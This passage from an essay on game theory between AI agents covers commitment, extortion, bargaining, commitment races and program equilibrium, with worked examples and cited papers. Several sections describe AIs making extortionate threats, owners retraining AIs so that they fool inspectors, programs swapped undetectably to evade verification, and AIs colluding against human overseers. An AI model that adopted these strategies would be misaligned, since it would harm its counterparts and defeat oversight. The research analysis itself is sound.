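| **Loses 11 by failing to punish** | −10 | −40 | $65 | $35 |
| **Gains 11 by punishing** | 1 | −40 | $70.50 | $29.50 |

The AI that enjoys punishing gets more because failed talks are no longer bad for it, but its owner still loses $10 if B refuses. If the AI gained 80 from punishing instead of 11, it would value failed talks at 70 and prefer them to a deal that pays its owner $65. It would then negotiate badly for its owner, who cares only about money.

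The new goal must also depend on whether B pays. If the AI valued damaging B's property regardless, B would gain nothing by paying. A utility function can make the AI damage the property only if B refuses, which makes it better suited to extortion than a display of rage.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI could make extortion cheaper and more common. An AI might threaten to reveal private information gathered by surveillance, or to hack a rival's AI and cut off its resources. If attackers improve faster than defenders, such threats might also be harder to detect. In the example above, suppose better hacking tools reduce A's cost of causing the damage from $10 to $2. A's share then rises from $65 to 50 + (40 − 2)/2 = $69. Even without the better tools, A could gain from building the means of attack. If that cost $12, A would be left with 65 − 12 = $53, which is $3 more than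 the equal split, while the two players together would be $12 poorer.

### Appearing less afraid of failure

A player can also gain by changing how risk-averse it appears. Suppose there is no threat, A's utility still equals its money, and B's utility is the square root of its money. B is now risk-averse, so it values a certain $25 as much as a coin toss for the whole $100, because √25 = 5 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. A would accept no less than $50 in place of the same toss.

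The Nash solution now maximises *x*√(100 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 66.7, so A gets $66.70 and B gets $33.30. B concedes more because it has more to fear from a breakdown in talks. If B could convince A that B's utility was also equal to its money, B would get $50.

Crawford and Varian (1979) and Sobel (1981) studied this incentive to distort preferences. It matters for AIs that plan to merge, because a successor built to carry out the Nash solution needs to know what both of them want. Suppose A and B are splitting $100 and both have square-root utility. If both report this honestly, each gets $50. If only A pretends that its utility is linear in money, A gets $66.70. If both pretend, each gets $50 again.

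Asking for simpler information does not easily remove this incentive to lie. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that a player can gain by lying under the Nash solution even if it reports only which items it wants. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) describes a method in which players rank their demands instead of assigning them numbers. When two players divide a cake in one example, one gets between 34 and 42 per cent, much as in the numerical theories, because the rankings also reflect the players' attitudes to risk. A player could presumably misstate a ranking as easily as a number.

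Verification would catch B if it merely lied. But B's owner could retrain B's AI before the inspection so that its utility really was equal to its money. The inspector would then correctly report that the AI isn't risk-averse, and B would get $50. Inspecting the AI more closely wouldn't expose this, because its reported goals are its real ones. The retraining changed the relation between the AI's goals and its owner's, and the owner's goals may not be open to inspection.

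Changing B's goals has a drawback that lying about them doesn't. Suppose the retrained AI stays in charge of B's $50 and can exchange it for an even chance of $105 or nothing. The AI takes the gamble, because its expected value is 0.5 × $105 = $52.50, which is more than $50. By B's old goals, the gamble is worth only 0.5 × √105 = 5.12, while the certain $33.30 that B would have got by being honest was worth √33.3 = 5.77. Verification can therefore discourage distortion if the inspected goals will keep governing what B does, as they would in a permanent merger. It discourages distortion much less if B's owner can send a delegate to the talks and replace it afterwards.

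Inspectors could ask to see the AI as it was before the talks began. Each party could give the other a fingerprint of its model's weights early on, and they could later bargain based on that model's goals. An owner who expected to negotiate one day and wanted an advantage would then have to distort the goals before handing over the fingerprint. This may be difficult if nobody knows yet what the negotiation will be about, but a general tolerance for risk would be useful in most negotiations.

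### What a threatener gains from inspection

One way to inspect another player's AI is to simulate it, by running a copy to see what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can do this at a cost. In its main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, the company takes both the savings and the profit, $150,000 in total. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated and stays away. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times in six and the company makes its AI cheat only 7 per cent of the time. Compared with staying away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

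In chicken, simulation can help the player whose AI is being simulated. Suppose somebody pays B to always simulate A's AI. B then swerves if A's AI is going to dare, which gives A 5, and dares if A's AI is going to swerve, which gives A 1. A therefore makes sure that its AI will dare. Kovařík and colleagues show that subsidised simulation removes both the equilibrium that favours the simulator and the mixed equilibrium. They list the threat game as another case of the same kind. If the target always reads the threatener's AI, it is worthwhile for the threatener to have an AI that carries out its threats.

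The subsidy matters because the outcome in which B dares and A swerves is still an equilibrium if B has to pay for the simulation, or can run it for free but doesn't have to. B is sure that A will swerve, so it has no reason to run the simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that a player who wants to be trusted might make its AI easier to understand or help pay for the simulation. A player making a threat has the same motive, because the threat works only if the target runs the simulation.

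A threatener can also gain by inspecting its target. Suppose A has committed to causing damage if B refuses to pay, and carrying out the threat would cost A $10. The damage would cost B either $20 or $40, with equal probability, and A doesn't know which. B would always pay $19 but would pay $39 only half the time, so demanding $39 would gain A an average of 0.5 × 39 − 0.5 × 10 = $14.50. A therefore demands $19. If A could first read how much B's AI valued the property, it would demand $19 when the damage would cost B $20 and $39 when it would cost $40. A's average gain and B's average loss would both rise from $19 to $29. B may have opened its AI to inspection for a good reason, such as a treaty, but A can use the same information to set its demand.

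This calculation goes beyond what Kovařík and colleagues proved. They assumed that a simulator always does what is best for itself once it knows the other player's action, which rules out threats that would leave the simulator worse off if carried out. They acknowledge that this limits their results. They also give a related example of harm from simulation, in which two partners could each gain 100 from a joint business and one protects its share with a password. If the other can simulate the first partner's choice of password, it can steal the money, so the first partner refuses to join and neither gains the 100.

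An AI might therefore want to keep some things private, but proof of honesty can make this difficult. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker would leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the surrounding fields if it was unsure. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence shows that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 in a raid and 40 when the castle is destroyed, an AI known to be capable of lying is always raided and loses 10, while one known to be honest loses 20 on average.

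### Can the target refuse to look?

A threat can't make its target give in unless the target understands it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* therefore argues that AIs may find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. If establishing what an AI will do takes a long and expensive inspection, a trading partner has reason to take part, but the target of a threat does not. Leskelä, who wrote the paper, compares the threatener to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages. A threatener could still commit itself in private, but she thinks this would be unwise, because it might have to carry out a threat that the target never believed.

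*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) makes a similar prediction about a technique in which AIs jointly simulate their meeting beforehand. In theory, the technique allows outcomes worse than any equilibrium of the original game. But each player would have to hand its decision to a compatible AI and agree to the simulation, so the paper predicts that players will use it only when they all hope to gain.

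However, B may find it hard not to inspect A's AI. Suppose A announces its threat and B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A has really bound itself. Without an inspection, B should refuse to pay, because its expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × $40 = $12, while paying would cost $15. With an inspection, B would pay only if the threat was real, and its expected loss would fall to 0.3 × $15 = $4.50. By then, B would be willing to spend up to $7.50 on the inspection. But if A expects B to inspect, A will make its threat real, and B will end up paying $15. Leskelä's argument therefore works best if B can commit in advance to not inspecting, and if A can see that commitment.

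Leskelä's argument doesn't cover simple automatic devices, which need no such inspection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Its purpose was to deter attack, but an extortionist could use a similar device. The target would only need to know that the device existed and what triggered it. Leskelä remarks that the Soviet Union weakened the system's effect by telling outsiders so little about it.

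A financial device could work in much the same way. Suppose A places $12 in a public account controlled by a short program that anyone can read. The program destroys the money if B refuses to pay and A fails to cause the damage. Causing the damage would cost A $10, so after a refusal A would rather cause it than lose the $12. The threat works even if B doesn't cooperate with A or learn anything about A's AI. B could avoid it only by never reading public information, or by keeping A from knowing that it had.

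These devices can fail if somebody gives the program false information about whether B has paid or whether A has caused the damage. This is easiest to prevent when the demand is simple, such as a single payment into a named account. If A wants B to share all its future discoveries fairly, no short program could judge whether B had complied. An AI could, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that coercion with AI-controlled weapons might become more common if threats could depend on complicated demands. But B would then have to trust the AI's judgement, and could check whether it was reliable only through the sort of inspection that Leskelä expects targets to refuse.

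The same survey notes that a commitment may be credible only if no human can stop it, which gives a threatener a reason to hand the decision to a machine. In this respect, a simple device is more convincing than an AI whose owner can retrain it. But a verified program may not control what the machine does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda gives the example of two robots that read each other's code before each presses a button. Unless someone has checked that the program's output moves the robot's hand, the robot may press a different button from the one its code selects.

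Another question in the agenda is whether AIs that are becoming harder to understand will hurry to make commitments while others can still read them. During that period, it would be risky for a target to rely on not knowing its rivals' commitments, because the rivals' AIs would still be easy to read and their owners would have a reason to publicise those commitments.

Refusing to look at proof of a rival AI's goals is hardest for a state that already inspects that AI under a treaty. Inspectors who check whether the AI will keep an agreement may also discover that it will punish anyone who rejects a later demand. A trusted arbitrator could do the inspection instead and report only whether the AI will honour the treaty. Leskelä suggests going further by giving the arbitrator a rule against extortion, so that it would refuse to certify threats. She expects most participants to want such a rule,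 because extortion destroys value on average and any of them might become a target.

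## What happens when both sides can commit?

When A gave its AI a goal of never swerving, B could only respond. If B can also retrain its AI, each player must decide whether to commit without knowing what the other will do. That decision is itself a game of chicken, and the option to commit can leave both players worse off.

### A game of chicken before the game

Suppose A and B simultaneously decide whether to adopt a goal of always daring. Each then inspects the other's AI, and they play chicken. The calculation below is a worked example, not a published result. It assumes that committing is free and permanent, that inspection always reveals the truth, and that a player who hasn't committed swerves against one who has. If neither has committed, both use the mixed equilibrium, in which each dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of about 2.67. The table gives each player's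 payoff according to their original goal.

| | B commits | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A stays flexible** | 1, 5 | 2.67, 2.67 |

This is the original chicken table with 2.67 in place of 3. If one player commits and the other stays flexible, neither gains by changing its own decision, so the game has two pure equilibria. Neither equilibrium ends in a crash, but the players still have to settle which one of the two players commits.

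If nothing distinguishes the players, each may commit with the same probability. The payoffs are the same as for visible darers in the population example, so each player does equally well by committing or staying flexible when the other commits with probability 7/37, or about 19 per cent.

The probability that both players commit is (7/37)², or 3.6 per cent, and they then certainly crash. Neither commits in 65.7 per cent of cases, and one in 36 of those also ends in a crash, which adds 1.8 percentage points. The total chance of a crash is 5.4 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent if nobody could commit. The ability to commit also lowers each player's expected payoff from 2.67 to 2.35.

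The result holds even if flexible players agree to swerve, for 3 each, instead of using the mixed equilibrium. The option to commit then puts them back in the original game of chicken, where each commits with probability 1/6 and expects 2.67. A worse crash makes players more cautious but doesn't remove the effect. If a crash is worth −97, each player commits only about 2 per cent of the time, but the chance of a crash still doubles, from one in 2,500 to about one in 1,250.

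Both players would therefore gain from a ban on committing, if they could enforce it. Without a ban, each would like to commit first so that the other swerves.

### The race to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this advantage could push advanced AIs into binding themselves too early. His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of whether somebody's earlier bad behaviour created the situation. He calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards" because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and not retaliate, and will give in to a credible threat themselves if they expect resisting to turn out worse.

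Concern for reputation usually keeps people from giving in to threats. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so even a child who cares only about consequences may resist. But if the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, protecting a reputation may not be worth the harm from resisting.

In a race to commit, going first helps an agent only if its rival learns of the commitment before making its own. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard, A gains nothing by being earlier. An agent that checks for its rival's commitment first will adapt to whatever it finds, so it has a reason to commit before checking.

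Agents also have a reason to wait, because they make better commitments when they know more. *Preemption or Wait and See?* studies this trade-off with two parties who must share a surplus of uncertain size. Each can commit to a demand before the size is known or wait until both can see it. A party that commits early may demand more than the whole surplus, and then the talks fail. But if the uncertainty is small enough, committing early is still the better choice whatever the other party does.

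Suppose B waits and will accept whatever A leaves. If A also waits, they split the surplus equally. When the surplus is equally likely to be anything from $90 to $110, A can demand $90 in advance and always get it, while waiting would get A $50 on average. When the surplus is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200, A's best advance demand is $100, which succeeds half the time and so is worth $50 on average, the same as waiting.

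Kokotajlo worries about what agents will commit to while they know little. In his example, two AIs each think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain. The AIs meet years later and go to war.

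The two standards can recommend similar divisions and still lead to conflict. Suppose, as before, that A and B divide $100, A's utility equals its money and B's utility is the square root of its money. The Nash solution gives A $66.70 and B $33.30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $61.80 and B $38.20, because each then has about 62 per cent of its maximum utility. If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to $104.90. Each thinks it is resisting exploitation, so they fight over less than $5. If each had adopted the other's standard, their demands would have added up to only $95.10.

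Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI might not foresee this and choose a better commitment, because the pressure to commit early acts on it before it has become wise enough to do so. People rarely carry out devastating threats, but *The Commitment Races problem* suggests that AIs could be different, because an AI might bind itself simply by altering its code, others might find its commitments easier to believe, and its victims might be less able to retaliate. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly that would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked.

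He said he held his claims weakly and was not certain that the problem was big. The two-sided game above also suggests a limit to the race. If A can't see whether B has committed, A should commit only if it thinks the chance that B has committed is below 7/37. An agent that believes everyone is racing therefore has a reason not to commit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others go further, arguing that capable agents could avoid such races altogether.

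The risk that both players commit also depends on how quickly they can verify each other's commitments. Suppose each picks a random moment within a 30-day period to commit, but holds back if it has already detected a commitment by the other. Both commit about 7 per cent of the time if detection takes one day, and 56 per cent of the time if it takes ten. Slow verification can therefore lead to a crash even if it is always accurate.

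### Bargainers who commit to too much

Economists studied incompatible commitments long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) formalized Schelling's account of bargaining. Two bargainers each try to commit to a demand, and each then learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. If their demands add up to more than is available, each decides whether to back down, and they fail to agree if neither does.

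In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) reports that every equilibrium of this model includes some chance of disagreement when a high penalty for backing down is unlikely. Bargainers who can usually back down with little loss risk little by making an aggressive demand, but occasionally both discover that the penalty is too high for them to withdraw.

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) reaches a starker conclusion. In its model, bargainers can pay a small cost to attempt a binding commitment, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If *q* is below 1, repeatedly ruling out strategies that are always worse than some alternative leaves only one outcome, which ends in conflict with probability *q*².

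Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and each tries to commit to taking all of it. Each attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In 81 per cent of cases both succeed, and nobody gets anything. In 18 per cent, only one succeeds, and that player takes the $100. In the remaining 1 per cent, both fail and split the money evenly. Each player gets $9.50 on average, compared with $50 if neither had tried to commit.

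Neither player does better by being the only one who doesn't try to commit. If A doesn't try, it gets nothing when B's attempt succeeds and $50 when it fails, an average of $5. If A tries, it expects $9.50 minus the small cost. If B's attempt could never fail, A would gain nothing by trying, so it would do better to save the cost and let B take everything. This is why Ellingsen and Miettinen find outcomes in which one player takes the whole surplus when commitments are perfectly reliable. They also find a third outcome in that case, with a high probability of conflict.

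Better commitment technology can therefore make both players poorer. In this example, each player expects $49.50 when commitment attempts succeed one time in ten, but $37.50 when they succeed half the time.

The model's assumptions make conflict especially likely. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that the bargainers can attempt commitments only before negotiations start. They also choose at the same time, so B gains nothing by being moderate. Suppose instead that B could announce an attempt to commit to $90 before A decided. A would expect $14 from staying flexible and $10.40 from trying to take everything, so it would stay flexible, and B would expect $86.

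A player whose rival demands everything has nothing to lose by resisting, but in chicken, resisting a committed rival leads to a crash worth −9, while yielding is worth 1. If attempts to commit can fail, both players will always try to commit only when the chance of success is below 7/37. Above that level, each player sometimes holds back for fear of a crash.

When both sides commit to incompatible demands, the deadlock may be temporary. In the model in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments end at random moments, and the bargainers agree once one of them lapses. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse more quickly. A goal that nobody could ever change would not lapse, so two AIs with permanent and incompatible goals might stay deadlocked.

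Bargaining theory has no single standard of fairness that every AI could adopt to prevent this. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that outcomes approach a generalised form of the Nash solution as both players' power to commit shrinks to nothing. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* considers bargainers who know each other well and face a large penalty for conceding. In his model, the outcome is instead the Kalai solution, which keeps the players' gains in a fixed ratio. Two developers who each followed the research carefully could still give their AIs incompatible ideas of a fair share.

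### Committing to a program

If both players commit unconditionally to driving straight, they crash, because neither commitment depends on the other. A program that reads the other player's code before acting can avoid this. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

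Two copies of McAfee's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, form such an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes mutual cooperation stable, which it is not when the players simply choose actions.

In 2010, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a much more general result, the commitment folk theorem. Earlier folk theorems concerned repeated games, in which players can punish cheating in later rounds. In a game of programs, the program can contain the punishment. The players agree on an outcome, and each submits a program that does its part if the other's program is the agreed one and otherwise takes whichever action hurts the other player most. This can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself while being punished. Some of these outcomes may require a shared source of randomness, such as a public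 coin toss.

In chicken, the worst a player can do to its rival is dare. The rival can still get 1 by swerving, so the theorem covers every achievable outcome that gives each player at least 1. Both players can get 3 each by submitting a matching program, which swerves against an exact copy of itself and dares against everything else. The table compares this program with programs that always take the same action.

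| | Matching program | Always dares | Always swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching program** | 3, 3 | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Always dares** | −9, −9 | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Always swerves** | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the matching program, both swerve and neither gains by switching. This improves on the original game, where mutual swerving was not an equilibrium. But neither player gains by switching if A submits the program that always dares and B submits the one that always swerves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players choose programs, because a program can ignore its opponent.

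The folk theorem therefore doesn't determine who yields. It shows which outcomes the players could sustain once they agreed on one, and in chicken these include A getting 5, B getting 5 and every lottery between those two outcomes. A could submit a program that accepts only a lottery in which A dares three times out of four, which is worth 4 to A and 2 to B. B could submit a program that accepts only the reverse. If each program dares when the other doesn't accept its lottery, they crash. The players still need to agree, but on which programs to submit instead of which actions to take.

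Even players who want the same outcome may not reach it if they write their matching programs slightly differently, because each program then fails to recognise the other and dares. In the prisoner's dilemma, this mismatch gives each player 1, which is what they would have expected without the programs, but in chicken it gives each −9.

A gentler punishment would reduce this danger. Suppose the program dares against a stranger only one time in six. A player who deviates then expects at most 2.67, less than the 3 it gets by matching. Two programs that fail to recognise each other also average 2.67 each. Researchers have developed other ways to make failed threats less harmful.

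A can also use a program to extort B. In the earlier example of a threat to B's property, A can submit a program that causes the $40 of damage unless B's program pays $15. B's best response is to submit a program that pays. The folk theorem allows this outcome because B loses less by paying than by being punished.

### Programs that look for proofs

Exact matching is a fragile way to recognise a cooperative program. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) proposed a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot can't be exploited as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots can recognise each other even if their programmers used different languages.

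At first sight, two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, removes the difficulty. It states that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. It applies to two FairBots as follows:

1. Take the statement "both programs will cooperate".
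2. If this statement had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 by examining the programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both will cooperate. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

A real program can't search for proofs for ever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that give up after checking every proof up to a certain length. Their program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot with such a limit. If the limit is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate. When Critch and colleagues presented the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, around 95 per cent guessed that the programs would run out of time and defect.

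CUPOD cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs still defect against each other, because the same argument works for the statement "both programs will defect". Critch and colleagues advise institutions to change their policies before revealing their inner workings, so that they cooperate when they have evidence of cooperation instead of defecting when they have evidence of defection. Otherwise, greater openness could destroy cooperation that depended on each side not understanding the other.

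Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a particular proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a DUPOC turns it into a CUPOD, and they showed that this symmetry forces the two programs to take opposite actions. A DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so the DUPOC must be the one that defects. They checked the result with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. They also refuted the answer Critch and colleagues had given to an exercise labelled easy, which shows that even experts can mispredict what two short programs will do when each can read the other.

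These programs never refer to payoffs, so the results also apply to chicken if we replace "cooperate" with "swerve" and "defect" with "dare". Two other rules are also attractive in chicken, because a player's best response is the opposite of its rival's action. The table gives the payoff to a player using each rule, assuming its search for proofs is long enough.

| Rule | Against a copy | Against a program that always dares | Against a program that always swerves |
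|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare unless the other provably swerves (DUPOC)** | 3 | −9 | 3 |
| **Swerve unless the other provably dares (CUPOD)** | −9 | −9 | 3 |
| **Dare unless the other provably dares** | −9 | 1 | 5 |
| **Swerve unless the other provably swerves** | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Two copies of a program will crash if each dares unless it can prove that the other will dare. Suppose one copy could prove this. The other would find the same proof about the first and swerve, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A reliable proof system contains no such proof, so neither copy finds one and both dare.

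The rule "swerve unless the other provably swerves" never crashes in the table. But a rival who knows a player is using it can submit a program that always dares, and get 5 while that player gets 1. DUPOC removes this incentive by crashing into any opponent it can't prove will swerve, so a rival who always dares gets −9. It also crashes into an opponent whose code is merely too complicated to analyse.

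Proofs about large neural networks are far beyond these methods. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* instead uses a language model to read the other player's code. This makes it practical to respond to programs that aren't exact copies of a player's own, but the language model can misread them, so its conclusions aren't guaranteed like a proof's.

### Secrets that each side would share on conditions

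The programs described so far are for games in which both players know the stakes. But states may go to war because one doesn't know how strong the other is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended the folk theorem to such cases by letting players also make the release of private information conditional.

In their main example, Country 1 offers to divide a territory with Country 2, which may be weak or strong. Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack. Suppose the territory is worth 1, a war reduces each country's payoff by 0.1, and Country 2 has an 80 per cent chance of winning if strong and 20 per cent if weak. A strong Country 2 expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, while a weak one expects 0.1.

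If Country 1 thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that Country 2 is strong, it does better to offer 0.1 than 0.7. A weak Country 2 accepts 0.1, but a strong one fights. A strong Country 2 could avoid the war by proving its strength and getting a better offer, say 0.75. But if an attack on its weak point would reduce this by 0.3, to 0.45, it prefers to fight.

Country 2 can make a conditional commitment to disclose its strength only if Country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.75 and not to attack the weak point. Country 1 then gets 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it would expect from a war with a strong opponent. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it would expect if the others punished it.

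This partly answers the worry that a threatener could use an inspection to find out how much its target would give up. The target could refuse to reveal anything unless the other AI has bound itself not to misuse the information. But the theorem assumes that players can read each other's commitments perfectly and can't disclose false information. It also doesn't determine which efficient outcome they reach. Country 1 could insist on offering 0.71 and Country 2 could insist on 0.89, and both would still prefer either division to war.

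### When players can read only part of a program

Real AIs will probably know much less about each other than these theorems assume. For example, a company might be able to question a rival's model but not see its weights. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents.

Duclaux and colleagues tested eight small programs in the prisoner's dilemma, varying how much each program could learn about its opponent and how confident it had to be before cooperating. For programs that required 80 per cent confidence, cooperation appeared suddenly. Mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but at 48 per cent there was also a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated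 only when they could identify their opponents exactly. The researchers did not regard more cooperation as necessarily good, because their main concern was that AIs might use knowledge of each other to collude against their human overseers.

They also proved that if both players can always change their program's behaviour without the other side noticing, the only outcomes that fixed programs can sustain are the pure equilibria of the original game. In chicken, those are the outcomes in which one player dares and the other swerves. Suppose A and B have both submitted the matching program. If A can replace it with one that looks identical but dares, B's program still swerves and A gets 5 instead of 3. B can do the same. The unequal outcomes remain possible however little the players can observe, because a program that always dares and a program that always swerves don't need to read anything.

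## Can a target refuse threats without causing the crash?

A player that always yields to a committed rival gives every rival a reason to commit. It could remove that reason by refusing all threats, or by accepting unfair demands only sometimes. But neither policy deters a rival that doesn't know about it, and a player that sticks to its policy after deterrence fails may cause the crash it was trying to prevent.

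### Refusing every threat

In the extortion example, A threatens to do $40 of damage to B's property unless B pays $15. Doing the damage would cost A $10. If A is sure that B will refuse, it leaves B alone.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described the appeal and the danger of this policy. He imagined two people on a desert island who can read each other's character perfectly. One becomes a person who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The second can end his slavery by becoming a person who always ignores threats, because the bomber can see the change and knows that he would only hurt himself by making a new threat. But in Parfit's sequel, the bomber briefly forgets the change and threatens him again to get a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational for the man to become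 someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore that one.

An extortionist that forgets nothing can still misjudge its target. If *p* is the chance that B will pay, a threat is worth 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10 dollars to A, so A will make it if it thinks *p* is above 40 per cent. If half of all possible targets pay and A can't tell which, A gains an average of $2.50 per threat by threatening everyone. Each target that pays loses $15, and each one that refuses loses $40. The threats would stop if enough targets refused, but a single target can't stop them by refusing.

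If A always threatens targets that pay, B loses $15 by paying. If refusing prevents a share *r* of threats, B loses $40(1 − *r*) on average by refusing, so refusing is better only if it prevents more than 62.5 per cent of threats.

B's policy of refusing threats can't prevent a threat that A bound itself to before learning of the policy. B could make an exception for such threats and lose $15 instead of $40, but A would then have a reason to commit before learning anything about B. Kokotajlo noted this problem with conditional commitments in general. While an agent is working out which exceptions to allow, it may realise that some rival will threaten it regardless, and give in by making an exception for that rival.

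In chicken, two players who both refuse to yield will crash. In an example from Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an AI might shape a rival's incentives before talks begin by committing never to accept less than 50 per cent. If the rival has already committed to demanding 70 per cent, the talks fail and each side does what it had planned to do if there was no deal.

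### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable without always destroying the deal. Suppose A proposes how to divide $10, and B can accept or reject the offer. If B rejects it, both get nothing. B thinks $5 each is fair, but A offers $4 and asks to keep $6. If B accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, A expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5. A would have done better to offer $5, which B always accepts.

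The same calculation works for any offer. The more A tries to keep, the less often B accepts.

| A keeps | B is offered | B accepts with probability just under | A expects just under | B expects about | Average loss to the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$6** | $4 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| **$7** | $3 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| **$8** | $2 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| **$9** | $1 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

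A target that refused every offer below $5 would deter unfair offers equally well, but it would get nothing whenever it received one. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B still gets $4 most of the time when A offers $4. This matters because A may sincerely believe that $6 is its fair share and not be trying to exploit B. In that case, the $10 deal fails one time in six, for an expected loss of about $1.67.

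Compared with an equal split, B bears almost all of that loss. Its expected payoff falls from $5 to $3.33, while A's stays just under $5, so A has only a slight reason to give up its standard of fairness. B could give A a stronger reason by accepting less often. If B accepted 75 per cent of the time, A would expect $4.50, but B would expect only $3.

The rule would still greatly improve the outcome for Kokotajlo's two AIs, which go to war over different standards of fairness. In the $100 version of that dispute, A demands $66.70 and B thinks A should get $61.80. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B would accept with a probability slightly below 61.80/66.70, so the deal would fail only about 7 per cent of the time.

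However, A can exploit the rule if it can make a second offer. Suppose A first demands $9, which B accepts with a probability of about 5/9, and offers an equal split if B refuses. A then expects 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 5 = $7.22, and B expects $2.78. B could prevent this by treating its first refusal as final. But A might have an honest reason to improve its offer, such as discovering that the deal is worth more than it thought, and B would then miss a good deal. B could instead refuse every opening offer, negotiate until A will go no further, and only then decide at random.

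### What would be fair in chicken?

Suppose A has committed to daring, and B swerves with probability *s*. A's expected payoff is 5*s* − 9(1 − *s*) = 14*s* − 9. To make the commitment unprofitable, B must keep this payoff below what A would get from a fair outcome, so B must first decide which outcome is fair.

| Outcome that B considers fair | Worth to A | B swerves with probability just under | Chance of a crash just over | B expects about |
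|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The mixed equilibrium** | 2.67 | 5/6 | 16.7% | −0.67 |
| **Both swerve, or a fair coin decides who dares** | 3 | 6/7 | 14.3% | −0.43 |
| **A dares three times in four** | 4 | 13/14 | 7.1% | 0.29 |

Because the game is symmetric, a payoff of 3 each is an obvious candidate for the fair outcome. Few real disputes are this symmetric. If A has more to gain from winning, or B has more to lose in a crash, the players may disagree about which lottery is fair, and their payoffs don't determine which of them is right.

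If B takes 3 as the fair value, then each time its policy fails to deter A, B averages 1.43 less than the 1 it would have got by swerving. Assuming a deterred A agrees that both will swerve, B does better with this policy than by always yielding if the policy deters A more than 42 per cent of the time. Always daring against a committed rival would have to deter A more than 83 per cent of the time to do better than always yielding.

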